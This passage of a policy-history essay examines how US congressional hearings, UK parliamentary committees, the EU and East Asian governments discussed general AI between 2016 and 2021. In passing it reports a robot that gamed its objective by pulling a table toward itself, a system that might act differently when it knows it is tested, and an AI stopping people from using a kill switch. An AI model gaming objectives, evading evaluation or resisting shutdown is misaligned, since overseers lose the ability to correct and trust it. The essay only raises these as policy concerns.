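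| Foreign competition | 2 | Lesko, Weber |
| The electricity grid | 1 | McNerney |

Three of the 29 questions were about AGI. One of these, from Marc Veasey, did not use the term, so a strict count would be two. A broader count could reach seven by adding Dana Rohrabacher's question about machines doing high-level jobs, Jerry McNerney's about measuring progress, and Elizabeth Esty's two about diversity and ethics, which she asked after saying that the issue for her was more about general AI. Even on the broader count, the other 22 questions were about the nearer-term effects of AI or how the government should deal with it.

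### Worst cases and lost jobs

Veasey, a Texas Democrat, mentioned the "doomsday-like comparisons" people had made about AI. He asked how much people should worry about the worst case and what would make development more responsible. Brockman returned to the internet comparison he had made to the Senate. He said thinking about AGI in 2018 was like thinking about the internet in the late 1950s, when a description of Uber would only have confused people. He expected AGI to bring that much change in far less time. Persons said that risks depend on context, so automated vehicles pose different risks from AI in finance. Neither man said how bad the worst case might be or how likely it was, and Veasey moved on to hackers.

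Daniel Lipinski asked what AI would do to jobs. Brockman said the internet had destroyed some jobs and created others, and that AI would be "no different". This is hard to reconcile with his own definition of AGI, because a machine that met it, unlike the internet, could also do most of the new jobs. No member pointed this out. Persons said "nobody really knows" how AI will affect jobs. He said the fears of the machine-breakers of the Industrial Revolution had often proved wrong because new technology created more jobs than it destroyed.

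Rohrabacher, a California Republican, came closest to noticing the problem. He asked whether AI would take over tedious, low-skilled work or whether machines would "perform better than human beings perform in high-level jobs". The second possibility is nearly OpenAI's definition of AGI, but Li answered instead of Brockman. She said that AI could take over some of a nurse's many tasks, such as typing up patients' charts, but that it was very hard to imagine machines replacing the whole profession. Rohrabacher was still worried that a small group would "keep their jobs and keep the money". Brockman had warned in writing that only people who owned a share in the technology might matter in society, but he did not respond to Rohrabacher's concern.

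Randy Weber asked how anyone could train workers for new jobs if the technology moved as fast as Brockman thought. Brockman said this was another reason to measure progress, and gave labelling data for self-driving cars as an example of new work. Weber then asked all three witnesses to agree that the new jobs would be worth the upheaval, and they did. Persons gave the example of toll collectors, saying that the electronic passes that replaced them had freed them "to perhaps do other things", but he did not say what they had gone on to do.

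Members also quoted figures selectively. In his opening statement, Veasey cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI would create 2.3 million jobs by 2020. The patent-law news site IPWatchdog noted in its account of the hearing that Gartner also expected AI to eliminate 1.8 million jobs.

### Ethics, diversity and foreign rivals

Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, asked Li who would decide what was ethical if it were written into law. Li said that government, universities and industry would have to discuss it together. "Are they already doing that, though?" Bonamici asked. She also asked whether anyone was bringing them together. Li said that some companies had started publishing principles, that academics were holding seminars, and that she hoped government would take part. She did not name anyone who was leading the discussion or say who would decide if the participants disagreed.

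Esty, a Connecticut Democrat, recalled working on bioethics as a young lawyer, when the Hastings Center was set up to study such questions, and asked whether AI needed similar centres. Li thought centres, boards and government committees could all help. Brockman said the ethics of AI should not be "in the hands solely of people like me". McNerney then asked about creating a federal agency for AI and whether it should report to Congress or to the administration. Brockman said existing agencies were enough. The agencies he praised ran contests and wrote reports, but none had authority over what OpenAI built, so his two answers did not explain who outside the company would oversee its work. Musk had told the governors in 2017 that an agency should come first. McNerney did not ask who would act if Brockman's measurements were alarming.

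Esty also feared that developers with similar backgrounds would produce AI with narrow results. Li said her own "doomsday scenario" would be waking up in 20 years to find that the field's leaders still lacked diversity. She mentioned biased loan decisions and face recognition that worked best on white men. Researchers could already measure such harms in 2018, so legislators could act on them more easily than on anything Brockman had described.

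Debbie Lesko asked which countries led in AI. Brockman said that the United States was first, that China and several European countries were investing heavily, and that the lead depended on attracting talented people from abroad. Foster later made the same point by telling Li that she might not have been able to come to the country under the immigration rules President Trump was proposing. Lesko also asked about espionage. Persons said it was unclear how much responsibility for protecting a private company's secrets belonged to the federal government and how much to the company.

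Weber, who had left time only for a yes or no, asked whether losing "dominance in AI" would put the country in a really bad spot, and all three witnesses said yes. Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who chaired the full committee, had compared China's reported $7 billion for AI through 2030 with the Pentagon's $600 million in 2016 in his opening statement. But $7 billion over twelve years is about $580 million a year, so by Smith's figures the Pentagon alone was spending slightly more a year than China.

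Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican, asked about crime and about AI in space. In response to the crime question, Brockman described a printed patch that could make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. He then brought up AGI unprompted, saying it would act on people's behalf throughout their lives, so anyone who subverted it could cause "very large-scale disruption". Palmer did not pursue this. Asked about space, Persons could say only that the Defense Department was working on it. Palmer expected private employers to outbid the government for experts, so he wanted to offer AI and cybersecurity students scholarships in return for four or five years of government service.

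### Universities and Congress's own expertise

Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, asked what would help universities excel at AI. Li wanted more money for basic research. Brockman said that universities were struggling to compete at all, because companies paid far more and had the computers. OpenAI's game-playing system had needed roughly 10,000 machines, and he did not see how an academic group could get access to that many. Tonko had not asked about AGI, but Brockman's answer was one of the more important of the day. If progress depended on computing power, as Brockman believed, only companies would soon be able to build the most advanced systems, and the government would have few independent experts with first-hand experience of them.

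Foster worried that Congress itself lacked expertise, which he blamed on cuts to the number and pay of congressional staff. He asked whether anyone on the panel thought Congress had enough technological capacity to deal with AI. He wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, a staff of scientists that had advised Congress until it lost its funding in the 1990s. The table counts his question under government organisation, but it also bears directly on AGI. Brockman and Persons had just given members very different impressions of how close AGI was, and Congress had hardly any staff who could examine the evidence and advise members whom to believe.

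The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology later printed a record of the hearing that includes written questions from four members. Both of Barbara Comstock's questions mentioned AGI. Neal Dunn, who had not spoken at the hearing, asked whether anyone could guarantee against AIs that are "psychopaths", like Norman, and whether flawed humans could create "a perfect consciousness". Norman was an image-labelling system that MIT researchers had trained on frightening pictures as an experiment, and it went on to give many new pictures frightening labels.

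Brockman warned Dunn not to take Norman as evidence that such traits might emerge in AI by themselves. Carbonell wrote that false data can confuse an AI system much as it can indoctrinate a child, and that the only possible guarantee of sanity was exposure to information that is mostly true and balanced. He declined to answer the question about consciousness because he did not know what a perfect consciousness would be. Dunn also asked whether an algorithm could override its data. Carbonell said yes. He explained that a neural network given overwhelming new data will forget what it learned before, so engineers have to add structures that make it follow important rules. In the other written questions, Foster asked about patents and Jacky Rosen asked about skills and biased data.

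### The "Game Changers" hearings

A subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee had already held three hearings on AI between February and April 2018. Will Hurd, a Texas Republican with a degree in computer science, chaired the subcommittee, and Robin Kelly of Illinois was its senior Democrat.

The most direct exchange about general AI in the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018) came on 14 February, when Thomas Massie asked what achievement would deserve a big prize. Massie, a Kentucky Republican, did not belong to the subcommittee, but he had worked on hardware at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1990s. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said the prize should go to a system that could work on many tasks without people retraining it by hand for each one, which he thought was very far off. Charles Isbell of Georgia Tech said he would give it for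 a machine as sophisticated as a child of three, four or five.

Massie then asked how many years it would take a machine to pass the Turing test, in which a person converses with it and tries to tell whether it is human. Amir Khosrowshahi of Intel said "twenty-plus". Isbell joked that it would happen the day after he died. Ian Buck of Nvidia, whose chips researchers used to train neural networks, compared the question to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but said "decades" when Massie pressed him. Etzioni called the test a measure of human gullibility and said machines would pass it much sooner than the others thought, but he put true human-level intelligence 20 to 25 years away or more. He was right to separate the two, since chatbots were passing for people in controlled text conversations by 2025.

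The third hearing, on 18 April, was about what government and industry should do. In its statement of purpose, the House Oversight Committee listed the challenges as bias, ethics, competitiveness, privacy and transparency. Hurd nevertheless asked Terah Lyons, who ran the Partnership on AI, about the next technical milestone. She said it was AI that could handle more general tasks. "Is that a decade? Is that 9 months? Is it 20 years?" he asked. She answered that it was probably decades, that the other witnesses might disagree, and that she was not the best person on the panel to explain what was delaying it. Hurd did not ask Jack Clark of OpenAI, who was on the same panel, and went on to ask another witness about bias.

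Kelly asked mostly about privacy and jobs. The news may have influenced her, because Mark Zuckerberg had explained to Congress the previous week how the firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Ben Buchanan, a Harvard cybersecurity researcher, had said in his opening statement that AI safety was subtler than the *Terminator* films suggested but that the risk was "still quite severe", and no one asked him to explain the risk.

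The United States controlled exports of satellite and nuclear technology because other countries could use them as weapons, and Darrell Issa, a California Republican, asked whether the Commerce Department needed similar authority over AI. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, Clark called this "a question of existential importance to, basically, the world". But he thought export controls did not really apply, because AI was software that ran on consumer hardware and relied on maths that people learn in high school. He proposed shared norms instead.

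Clark was right that a government can't stop people from copying software or learning maths, but wrong to suggest that ordinary hardware would be enough for the most advanced systems. Buck had told the same subcommittee in February that the leading companies' systems relied on thousands of specialised chips, and in June Brockman told Tonko about the 10,000 machines, a scale at which export officials can count the chips.

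### Clark on measurement

Clark's main request in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018) was for what he called a "measurement moonshot". He listed things that nobody could measure well. Self-driving car companies kept their performance figures secret, and robotics researchers had no standard environments for testing. There was little information on where governments and companies were using AI, and little coordinated evaluation of whether it was ready for fields such as health care. Clark knew the problem firsthand because he helped produce the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks progress in AI.

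He suggested making the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the main government agency for measuring AI and holding more public competitions. Like Foster, he raised the idea of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which by his account had produced more than 700 reports between 1972 and 1995. He told the subcommittee that measurement would give officials early warning, so they could regulate before AI caused harm. As an example, he told Kelly that he could not say how many jobs would disappear if a new industrial robot arrived in a manufacturing region, because nobody had done the work needed to predict it.

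Brockman made much the same request in June, but he wanted measurement so that the government could prepare for AGI. In April, Clark had justified it by its use for jobs, security and American leadership. He did not mention AGI in his spoken statement, although he attached OpenAI's Charter to his written testimony. Because he was speaking to the Oversight Committee, he also proposed a contest to remove waste in government. It was sensible to speak to members' interests, but a legislator who heard only Clark could have supported everything he asked for without learning that OpenAI expected to need it for AGI.

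Hurd asked whether courts and police should use algorithms to predict crime. Clark said they should be very cautious, and explained why with a story about a robot that OpenAI had trained to reach for a water bottle on a table. Instead of picking up the bottle, the robot learned to pull the table towards itself, which met its objective in a way nobody wanted. The story would also have suited a discussion of AGI.

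### The September white paper

In *Rise of the Machines*, published in September, Hurd and Kelly (2018) reported what they had learned from the hearings. They took general AI to mean a system that can do more than one task and move between tasks by reasoning. Citing Etzioni, they called such systems "underdeveloped at this time", and they said all their own examples concerned narrow AI. The paper shares its title with a *Terminator* film, but the four challenges they discussed were jobs, privacy, bias and malicious use.

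Hurd and Kelly chiefly recommended more federal money for research. They wanted agencies to check whether existing privacy laws already covered AI, and they wanted any algorithm that the government used for important decisions about people to be open to inspection. They also said officials should find out whether existing rules were adequate before writing new ones, and should keep in mind that the federal government had mostly refrained from regulating the internet in the 1990s.

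Clark had some influence on them. They quoted the report on malicious uses of AI that OpenAI had co-written, recommended a national competition, cited the AI Index and gave NIST a leading role. But they wanted measurement mainly as a basis for safety and security standards, which they thought should come before any new regulation. They did not adopt his idea of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, and they did not ask anyone to forecast when more general systems would arrive.

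In April, Hurd asked about timelines and was told "probably decades". Five months later, with staff and all the time he needed, he left the subject out and recommended nothing about general AI. This omission is the best available evidence of what a question about timelines meant. Hurd may only have been curious, or Lyons may have reassured him.

### How far questions reveal concern

A count of questions doesn't reliably show what members cared about. A member may raise a fear because he shares it, because his constituents do, or because he wants an expert to dismiss it on the record. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Congress hearings on AI show it has no answers either*, for example, reported that Veasey "asked earnestly" about doomsday scenarios. He may have been earnest, but he attributed the fear to other people, and in his opening statement he had talked about energy, privacy and jobs.

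Each member had only five minutes, including the answers, which also pushed them towards questions that a witness could answer quickly. Lipinski had to interrupt Persons's answer about the timeline to fit in his question about jobs. A member who wanted to test Brockman's forecast would have needed several rounds of follow-up, with no time left for anything else.

Staff probably wrote some of the questions, since Comstock, Dunn and Rosen each sent several witnesses the same written questions word for word. Comstock's written questions closely follow the purpose staff gave for the hearing, which was to examine research towards AGI. When she questioned witnesses aloud, she asked about education and about how universities and industry could work with government. Her written questions may therefore reflect what staff wanted in the record more than her own worries. Foster's questions seem more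 personal. He had used neural networks as a physicist, and he said he had stayed up far too late the previous night reading the report on malicious uses.

Several members spoke for their districts. Tonko spent most of his time describing AI projects at two institutions in his district. Palmer mentioned a federal institute for computer forensics, Bonamici a centre at the University of Oregon, and Rosen a programme at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. McNerney, who asked about the electricity grid, had co-founded a congressional caucus on it. Because of these interests, the members would have asked much the same questions whatever Brockman had said about AGI.

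The choice of witnesses also affected what members asked. Li represented an education charity that works to bring underrepresented students into AI, so members asked her about education and diversity. Carbonell, who had written about the path to AGI, was absent. In February, the Oversight subcommittee heard from two chip companies, a university and a research institute, all of which could expect to benefit from the extra research money that Hurd and Kelly later recommended.

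The count suggests that general AI was not a priority for most members, even though the hearing was partly devoted to it. That does not mean they were unconcerned. Lipinski's questions showed little of his concern, but he called AI the stuff of dreams and said he strongly feared that it could also be the stuff of nightmares. He expected that Congress would one day have to deal with the questions science fiction raised about intelligent robots, and said "we need to be ready".

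Members' later actions are better evidence of their concerns than their questions are, because sponsoring a bill takes more effort than asking a question. Concern about AGI would have led to a bill requiring an agency to track progress towards general systems, a request for GAO to study the timeline properly, or letters asking OpenAI and DeepMind for their forecasts. Comstock introduced a bill on the day of the hearing that directed NIST to support AI and data science. That bill would be evidence of concern about AGI only if it required NIST to measure how general AI systems were becoming. Evidence of Foster's and Lesko's concerns would be whether he kept trying to restore funding for the Office of Technology Assessment and whether she worked on protecting AI laboratories from spies.

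McNerney followed up by sponsoring the AI in Government Act, which Congress passed in December 2020. The act set up a centre to help federal agencies adopt AI, which fits his question about how the government should organise itself but has little to do with AGI. A lack of later action by three of the twelve would not show a lack of interest, because Comstock and Rohrabacher lost their seats in November 2018 and Esty did not run again.

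## Britain, the European Union and East Asia, 2016 to 2021

British MPs asked scientists about general AI two years before Brockman spoke to the House of Representatives. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The government could not produce one, so the committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI. The committee first heard witnesses on 24 May 2016, the same day White House officials began their workshops.

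### What MPs heard in 2016

In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the chair, Conservative MP Nicola Blackwood, opened with Elon Musk's remark about summoning the demon and asked where AI really stood. Nick Jennings, who sat on a Royal Society working group and had recently been a government chief scientific adviser, replied first. He said that narrow AI was already in everyday use but that general AI was "an extremely long way away".

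Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, apologised for asking "the 'Terminator' question" of whether AI might get out of control even in the medium term. Jennings said it would not trouble anyone in the room in their lifetime, because nobody knew how to get from existing machines to that kind of AI. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre for the UK Atomic Energy Authority, thought science fiction distracted people from jobs and growth. Stringer noted that the witnesses were not ruling it out. Philip Nelson, who chaired the research councils that fund British science, answered that if people used the technology well and regulated it properly, "those scenarios are headed off right away".

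Nelson's answer depended on regulators being able to check what such a system might do. A few minutes earlier, Jennings had told another member that researchers did not know, in general, how to verify software that keeps adapting after release.

In the second half of the session, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, told the committee that in several surveys the average AI expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. He acknowledged that people who choose to work on AI may be optimists. The survey results conflicted with Jennings's evidence, since a healthy forty-year-old in the room had a good chance of living to 2050. But Jennings had finished giving evidence, and nobody asked him about the figures. Blackwood repeated the 10% estimate to Richard Moyes, a campaigner on autonomous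 weapons, who said he had no idea about general AI, and she moved on to ethics.

Cotton-Barratt also told the MPs he thought it was too early for legislators to settle the long-term questions. But any rules they wrote for existing systems should still work if those systems became radically more capable, he advised, because institutions are hard to change once they are set up. Legislators could follow this advice without taking a view on when that might happen.

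Three members of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee visited DeepMind on 6 June. Mustafa Suleyman described the company's work, and Demis Hassabis joined him for questions. The visit note in the committee's report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), covers Atari games, AlphaGo, ethics, safety and a kidney injury detection app that did not use AI. It does not mention general AI, although DeepMind's purpose was to build it. The company's written evidence contained a small hint of that purpose in its statement that AlphaGo could not "for the moment" do anything except play Go.

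The committee published its conclusions on 12 October 2016, the same date as the White House report. It wrote that people were still debating when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible at all. It also quoted a warning by Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". The philosopher Huw Price was one of its sources for saying that general AI did not yet exist. His submission to the committee, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, was specifically about the long term. Price had founded a Cambridge centre on existential risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype.

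The MPs cited Cotton-Barratt on other subjects, including medical data, but left his dates out of their passage on general AI. Their one technical judgment there was that machines translated badly because they did not understand language as people do, and that such understanding would require general AI. Within weeks Google began moving its translation service to neural networks, which greatly improved it, and large language models later translated very well. Either good translation had never required general AI, or systems that could translate well were closer to general AI than the MPs supposed.

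In 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee thought it "too soon" to set rules for the whole field of AI. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, to advise on, among other things, any regulation of AI needed to set "limits to its progression". None of the American bodies that had considered general AI by then had recommended anything so direct. But Tania Mathias, the committee's interim chair, did not present the commission as a precaution against superintelligence. The committee's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) quotes her as saying that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots of *Star Wars*.

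The government replied on 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* (2016). The government never set up the commission. In November 2017 it instead announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose early work was mostly on biased algorithms and targeted advertising.

### Bostrom and Wooldridge before the Lords

The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, appointed its own Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017. Eight of its members visited DeepMind that September, and the company was more forthcoming with them than it seems to have been with the MPs. The committee's report, *AI in the UK* (2018), says DeepMind's objectives included developing "the world's first general purpose learning machine that can adapt to any task". The visitors heard that AI was in its infancy, that no one could fully understand what future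 systems would be able to do, and that premature regulation might hinder research. They also discussed a kite mark, a label for products that meet an agreed standard, though this would suit a medical app better than a machine whose abilities nobody could predict.

Nick Bostrom was one of the first three witnesses at the committee's opening session on 10 October 2017. The chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, asked about opportunities and risks over the coming decade, so Bostrom talked about search engines, self-driving cars, surveillance and weapons rather than the subject of his book. Asked what limited the technology, he said that machines had very little ability to reason, use common sense or truly understand language, and that it was unclear how much progress researchers would make on those problems in ten years.

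Michael Wooldridge, who headed computer science at Oxford, had told the committee in writing that there had been essentially no progress in general AI. Viscount Ridley, a science writer, asked how that fitted with machines that could learn from scratch and so, in a sense, learn anything. According to the UK Parliament's transcript, Wooldridge answered that general AI was the dream of conscious, self-aware machines that could hold a conversation like the one they were having. He said the real progress had been on narrow tasks, where a program could practise on many examples of right and wrong answers. He described general AI as "not in sight" but did not call it impossible.

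Lord Giddens, a sociologist, wondered whether artificial general intelligence was impossible in principle. He cited the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle argued that a computer likewise handles symbols without understanding them. Giddens thought a machine would have to live in human society to understand meaning, and that this mattered for how far AI would take over jobs. Bostrom replied that the word "apple" was an empty symbol in older programs, but that a neural network learns to recognise apples from pictures, and a robot could connect the word with picking one up.

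Wooldridge and Giddens both set a harder test than competence. If the person in Searle's room always gave good answers, the people outside could use the room as a translator, regardless of what the person understood. Ridley's question was the better guide to what happened next, because one learning method turned out to handle a very wide range of tasks.

Bostrom raised the long term when the Bishop of Oxford asked him about ethics. He said it might not be too early to commit to the principle that the "machine intelligence era" should benefit all of humanity, not one corporation or nation. He added that he was not proposing a law for the following year, and he agreed with Wooldridge that Britain did not need a general AI law. No one on the committee asked him when general AI might arrive or whether it could destroy humanity.

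The Lords reported in April 2018 that there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI, citing only Wooldridge's written evidence. They acknowledged discussing superintelligent machines, but concluded that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane". They wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own fields, under five ethical principles. They also proposed a global summit on norms for AI. Britain hosted a summit on the safety of advanced AI in November 2023, though for reasons closer to Bostrom's than to the Lords'.

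One of their recommendations on research looks worse in hindsight. They urged Britain to look beyond deep learning, which needs large amounts of data. A Cambridge start-up, Prowler.io, had told them that "we need big knowledge, not big data". It made sense to keep studying other methods, but two months later Brockman told Congress that larger networks and more computing power might be enough to reach general AI within years.

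The headline of UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) gave the committee's message. The day after the report, The Entrepreneurs Network, a London think tank, complained in *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) that the Lords had set superintelligence aside. When the House debated the report that November, Martin Rees, a member of the Lords, called it timely and balanced. He also described machine learning as a "potentially stupendous" breakthrough that was "still at the baby stage" (*Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, 2018). In January 2026 the Lords debated superintelligent AI itself. Tarassenko (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Debate*, took his definition from Google DeepMind, whose highest level of AI outperforms all human beings.

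### Dominic Cummings and the 2021 strategy

Dominic Cummings, who became Prime Minister Boris Johnson's chief adviser in July 2019, was probably the most powerful person in any Western government to take a serious interest in AGI before ChatGPT. He had run the campaign to leave the European Union and wrote long blog essays about science and government. One from March 2019 had the phrase "nuclear/AGI safety" in its title. Cummings thought that nuclear near-accidents showed how badly governments manage very dangerous technology, and that governments would have to become far more competent before they could manage AGI.

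In January 2020 Cummings advertised on his blog for data scientists, economists and "weirdos and misfits with odd skills" to work in Downing Street. His main legacy for research was the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a funder of high-risk science modelled on the Pentagon's DARPA, but the government did not give it a mission to build or control AGI. The pandemic took up most of his last year in office. Hassabis attended a meeting of the government's scientific advisers in March 2020 to discuss the virus. There is no public record of whether Cummings ever commissioned official work on AGI.

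In September 2019, Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators" from the future. In the National AI Strategy of 22 September 2021, his government wrote that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. A non-aligned system is one whose goals differ from what people want. The government added that concern about such systems was not confined to the fringes of the field, and that AI could change the world long before any machine "wakes up".

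The government also committed its Office for AI to coordinating work across departments to assess long-term risks. This work would include checking whether officials had enough technical expertise. The government would monitor progress in AI more precisely, as Brockman and Clark had asked Congress to do in 2016 and 2018. Officials would also work with the security services to treat "narrow and more general AI" as a top-level security issue. The passage was a small part of a strategy mostly about skills, investment and business, and it included no timeline, budget or restriction on developers. Even so, the British government had gone further than the White House in 2016.

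The government has not published an account of who wrote the passage or why. Cummings had left ten months earlier, so he could have influenced it only through colleagues or earlier work. *Future Proof*, a report published in June 2021 by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, may have influenced it more directly. The report, co-written by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute, asked the government to track progress in AI and recruit more technical experts. The strategy promised work on both. Johnson also quoted Ord in a speech about climate change at the United Nations on the day the strategy came out. These links show that people close to the government were reading the same philosophers, but not that any of them drafted the passage.

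### The European Parliament and "electronic persons"

The European Parliament considered machines smarter than people while it was working on the question of who should pay when a robot causes harm. Under ordinary liability law, a victim can sue the manufacturer for a defect or the owner for carelessness, but a robot that learns from experience might do damage that neither could have foreseen. Mady Delvaux, a socialist member from Luxembourg, led the Parliament's work on the question.

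Her draft of May 2016 warned that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades", and that if people did not prepare, they might lose control of their creation and perhaps the ability to ensure the survival of the species. Members passed the resolution on 16 February 2017 by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. By then they had removed the reference to decades and the warning about control and survival, leaving only a statement that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

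The resolution asked the European Commission, which alone can propose most EU laws, to consider compulsory insurance for robots, a compensation fund, a public register and a European agency for robotics. An attached code of conduct for designers called for "kill switches". A kill switch is sensible for a factory arm, but the resolution did not address Bostrom's point that a capable system might stop people from using the switch.

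The most controversial idea in the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics was that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" liable for damage they caused. Supporters compared this to company law, which lets a company own money, take out insurance and be sued even though it isn't conscious. They argued that a robot with its own insurance fund could compensate victims without a long search for the human at fault. In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter. They said the proposal relied on an overestimate of what even the most advanced robots could do, and would let manufacturers avoid responsibility. The second objection was stronger, because a manufacturer could give the robot a small fund and leave victims to sue the robot. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and the Parliament itself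 rejected the idea in October 2020.

### The Commission's experts disagree about the long term

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to an expert group that would write ethics guidelines for AI. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired it. The members came from companies, universities and civil society, and included Jaan Tallinn, who had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with Huw Price.

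The group's draft of December 2018 had a short passage on "potential longer-term concerns". Its examples included machines with subjective experience and AGI that improved itself without supervision. The members stated in the draft that they had not been able to agree about this passage. Those who wanted to keep it argued, as in ordinary risk management, that although the probability might be very low, the harm could be very large, so someone should reassess the danger regularly. Doing so would take almost no resources and would not require believing that AGI was near.

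Other members thought such machines were unrealistic. Guidelines are for people building or buying systems now, and a developer of recruitment software can do nothing about self-improving AGI. Many researchers outside the group also feared that talk of superintelligence distracted from surveillance and discrimination, which were already hurting people. That concern is a good reason to keep the passage short, but it does not show that the risk is unreal.

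The final guidelines of April 2019 were a compromise. The group kept a paragraph recommending regular assessment of long-term concerns but moved AGI and superintelligence into a footnote. There it wrote that some people considered them examples of such concerns, while many others believed them unrealistic.

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" that month in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning researcher, had collected "red lines", things that Europeans should never do with AI, such as using systems that people could no longer understand and control. According to Metzinger, industry representatives wanted the phrase removed, and the group turned the prohibitions into "critical concerns". He complained that the group had only four ethicists, but he thought the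 guidelines were the best in the world so far and that Europe should build on them.

Metzinger's complaint that the guidelines ignored long-term risks was slightly unfair, since the paragraph on them was still there, but he was right that it had little force. The group did not say who should carry out the regular assessments or what finding would require a response. When the Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, it based the rules on what people used a system for and included none specific to general AI.

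### South Korea and Japan

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016, and large audiences in South Korea, China and Japan followed the games. Two days after the last game, South Korea's president, Park Geun-hye, announced that the government would spend 1 trillion won (about $860 million) on AI over five years. She said that Koreans were lucky to have learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. The government also arranged for Samsung, LG, Hyundai and other large companies to back a new research institute.

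Park treated AlphaGo as a warning about foreign competition, while Hassabis regarded it as a step towards general AI and hoped to use its learning methods on other problems. South Korea's plans concentrated on industrial uses, education and jobs, and included little about general AI. The White House also separated general AI from these concerns that year, but it asked researchers how to recognise whether general AI was coming.

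Japan paid more attention to control. At a meeting of G7 ministers in April 2016, Sanae Takaichi, the minister for internal affairs and communications, proposed that countries discuss common principles for AI research. An expert conference under her ministry then drafted guidelines, released in July 2017, that included controllability among nine principles. The guidelines recommended that developers test a system in a closed laboratory or a "sandbox", an isolated computing environment, before releasing it. They also recommended that developers consider whether people, or other trustworthy AI systems, could supervise the system effectively, and whether they could shut it down or disconnect it from the network.

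These recommendations were mainly for the narrow AI of the time, though the drafters also allowed for more general systems. The drafters anticipated much of what developers later did with large language models, including using one AI to monitor another. But sandbox testing works only if a system behaves in the sandbox as it would outside. A system that knew it was being tested might behave differently, and the drafters did not explain how developers would detect this.

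The guidelines were voluntary and, according to their title, intended only "for international discussions". Even so, Preferred Networks, one of Japan's leading machine-learning companies, withdrew from the conference before the draft was finished because it thought the guidelines would hold back research. Their main effect was probably diplomatic. Japan promoted its principles in international talks, and in 2019 both the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the G20 adopted AI principles that included human oversight and safety.

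### China's plan, the Beijing principles and an institute for general AI

China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. By then its core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion.

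Most of the plan was about factories, hospitals, cities, courts and the armed forces, and building AGI was not among its targets. However, its research programme included brain-inspired computing and machines that could learn and reason more independently, which some scientists considered routes to general AI. The State Council called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" and for laws and ethical standards to develop alongside it.

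Chinese researchers wrote about AGI more directly in the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute backed by the science ministry and the city government, issued them with leading universities and an industry alliance. The last of the fifteen principles encouraged continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. A month earlier, the Commission's experts had put superintelligence in a footnote. Another of the Beijing principles called for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". The principles had no legal force. In June 2019 a committee under the science ministry issued national principles, which more cautiously called for research on the risks of "more advanced" AI.

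The Chinese state also began to fund AGI by name. In 2020 Song-Chun Zhu, a Chinese-born computer scientist, left the University of California, Los Angeles, to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence with support from the national and city governments. Zhu doubted that a system could become generally intelligent by predicting text. He wanted one that, like a child, learned from little data and understood physical cause and effect, people's intentions and its own values. His institute later presented Tong Tong, a virtual little girl who could tidy a simulated room without step-by-step instructions. This was a serious attempt at AGI, but very different from the large models that OpenAI was building at the time.

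### Was China pursuing AGI?

Scholars were still arguing in 2026 about what these documents and institutes revealed. William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have made the fullest case that China was pursuing AGI. Their *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022) surveyed Chinese-language papers and research institutes and found many scientists, often with state money, who worked on machine learning, brain-inspired AI and links between brains and computers, and who openly described general AI as a goal. They later argued that Americans who watched only large language models might miss other routes to AGI, such as Zhu's. In 2025 they pointed to Wuhan, which was working with Zhu's institute and others to try out AI in everyday life.

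Further evidence on this side dates from after ChatGPT's release. In March 2023 Zhu urged China's top political advisory body to treat AGI like the country's nuclear and satellite programmes of the 1960s. The following month the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to "general artificial intelligence" and its risks. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said that AGI was his company's aim, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive said the same of Alibaba.

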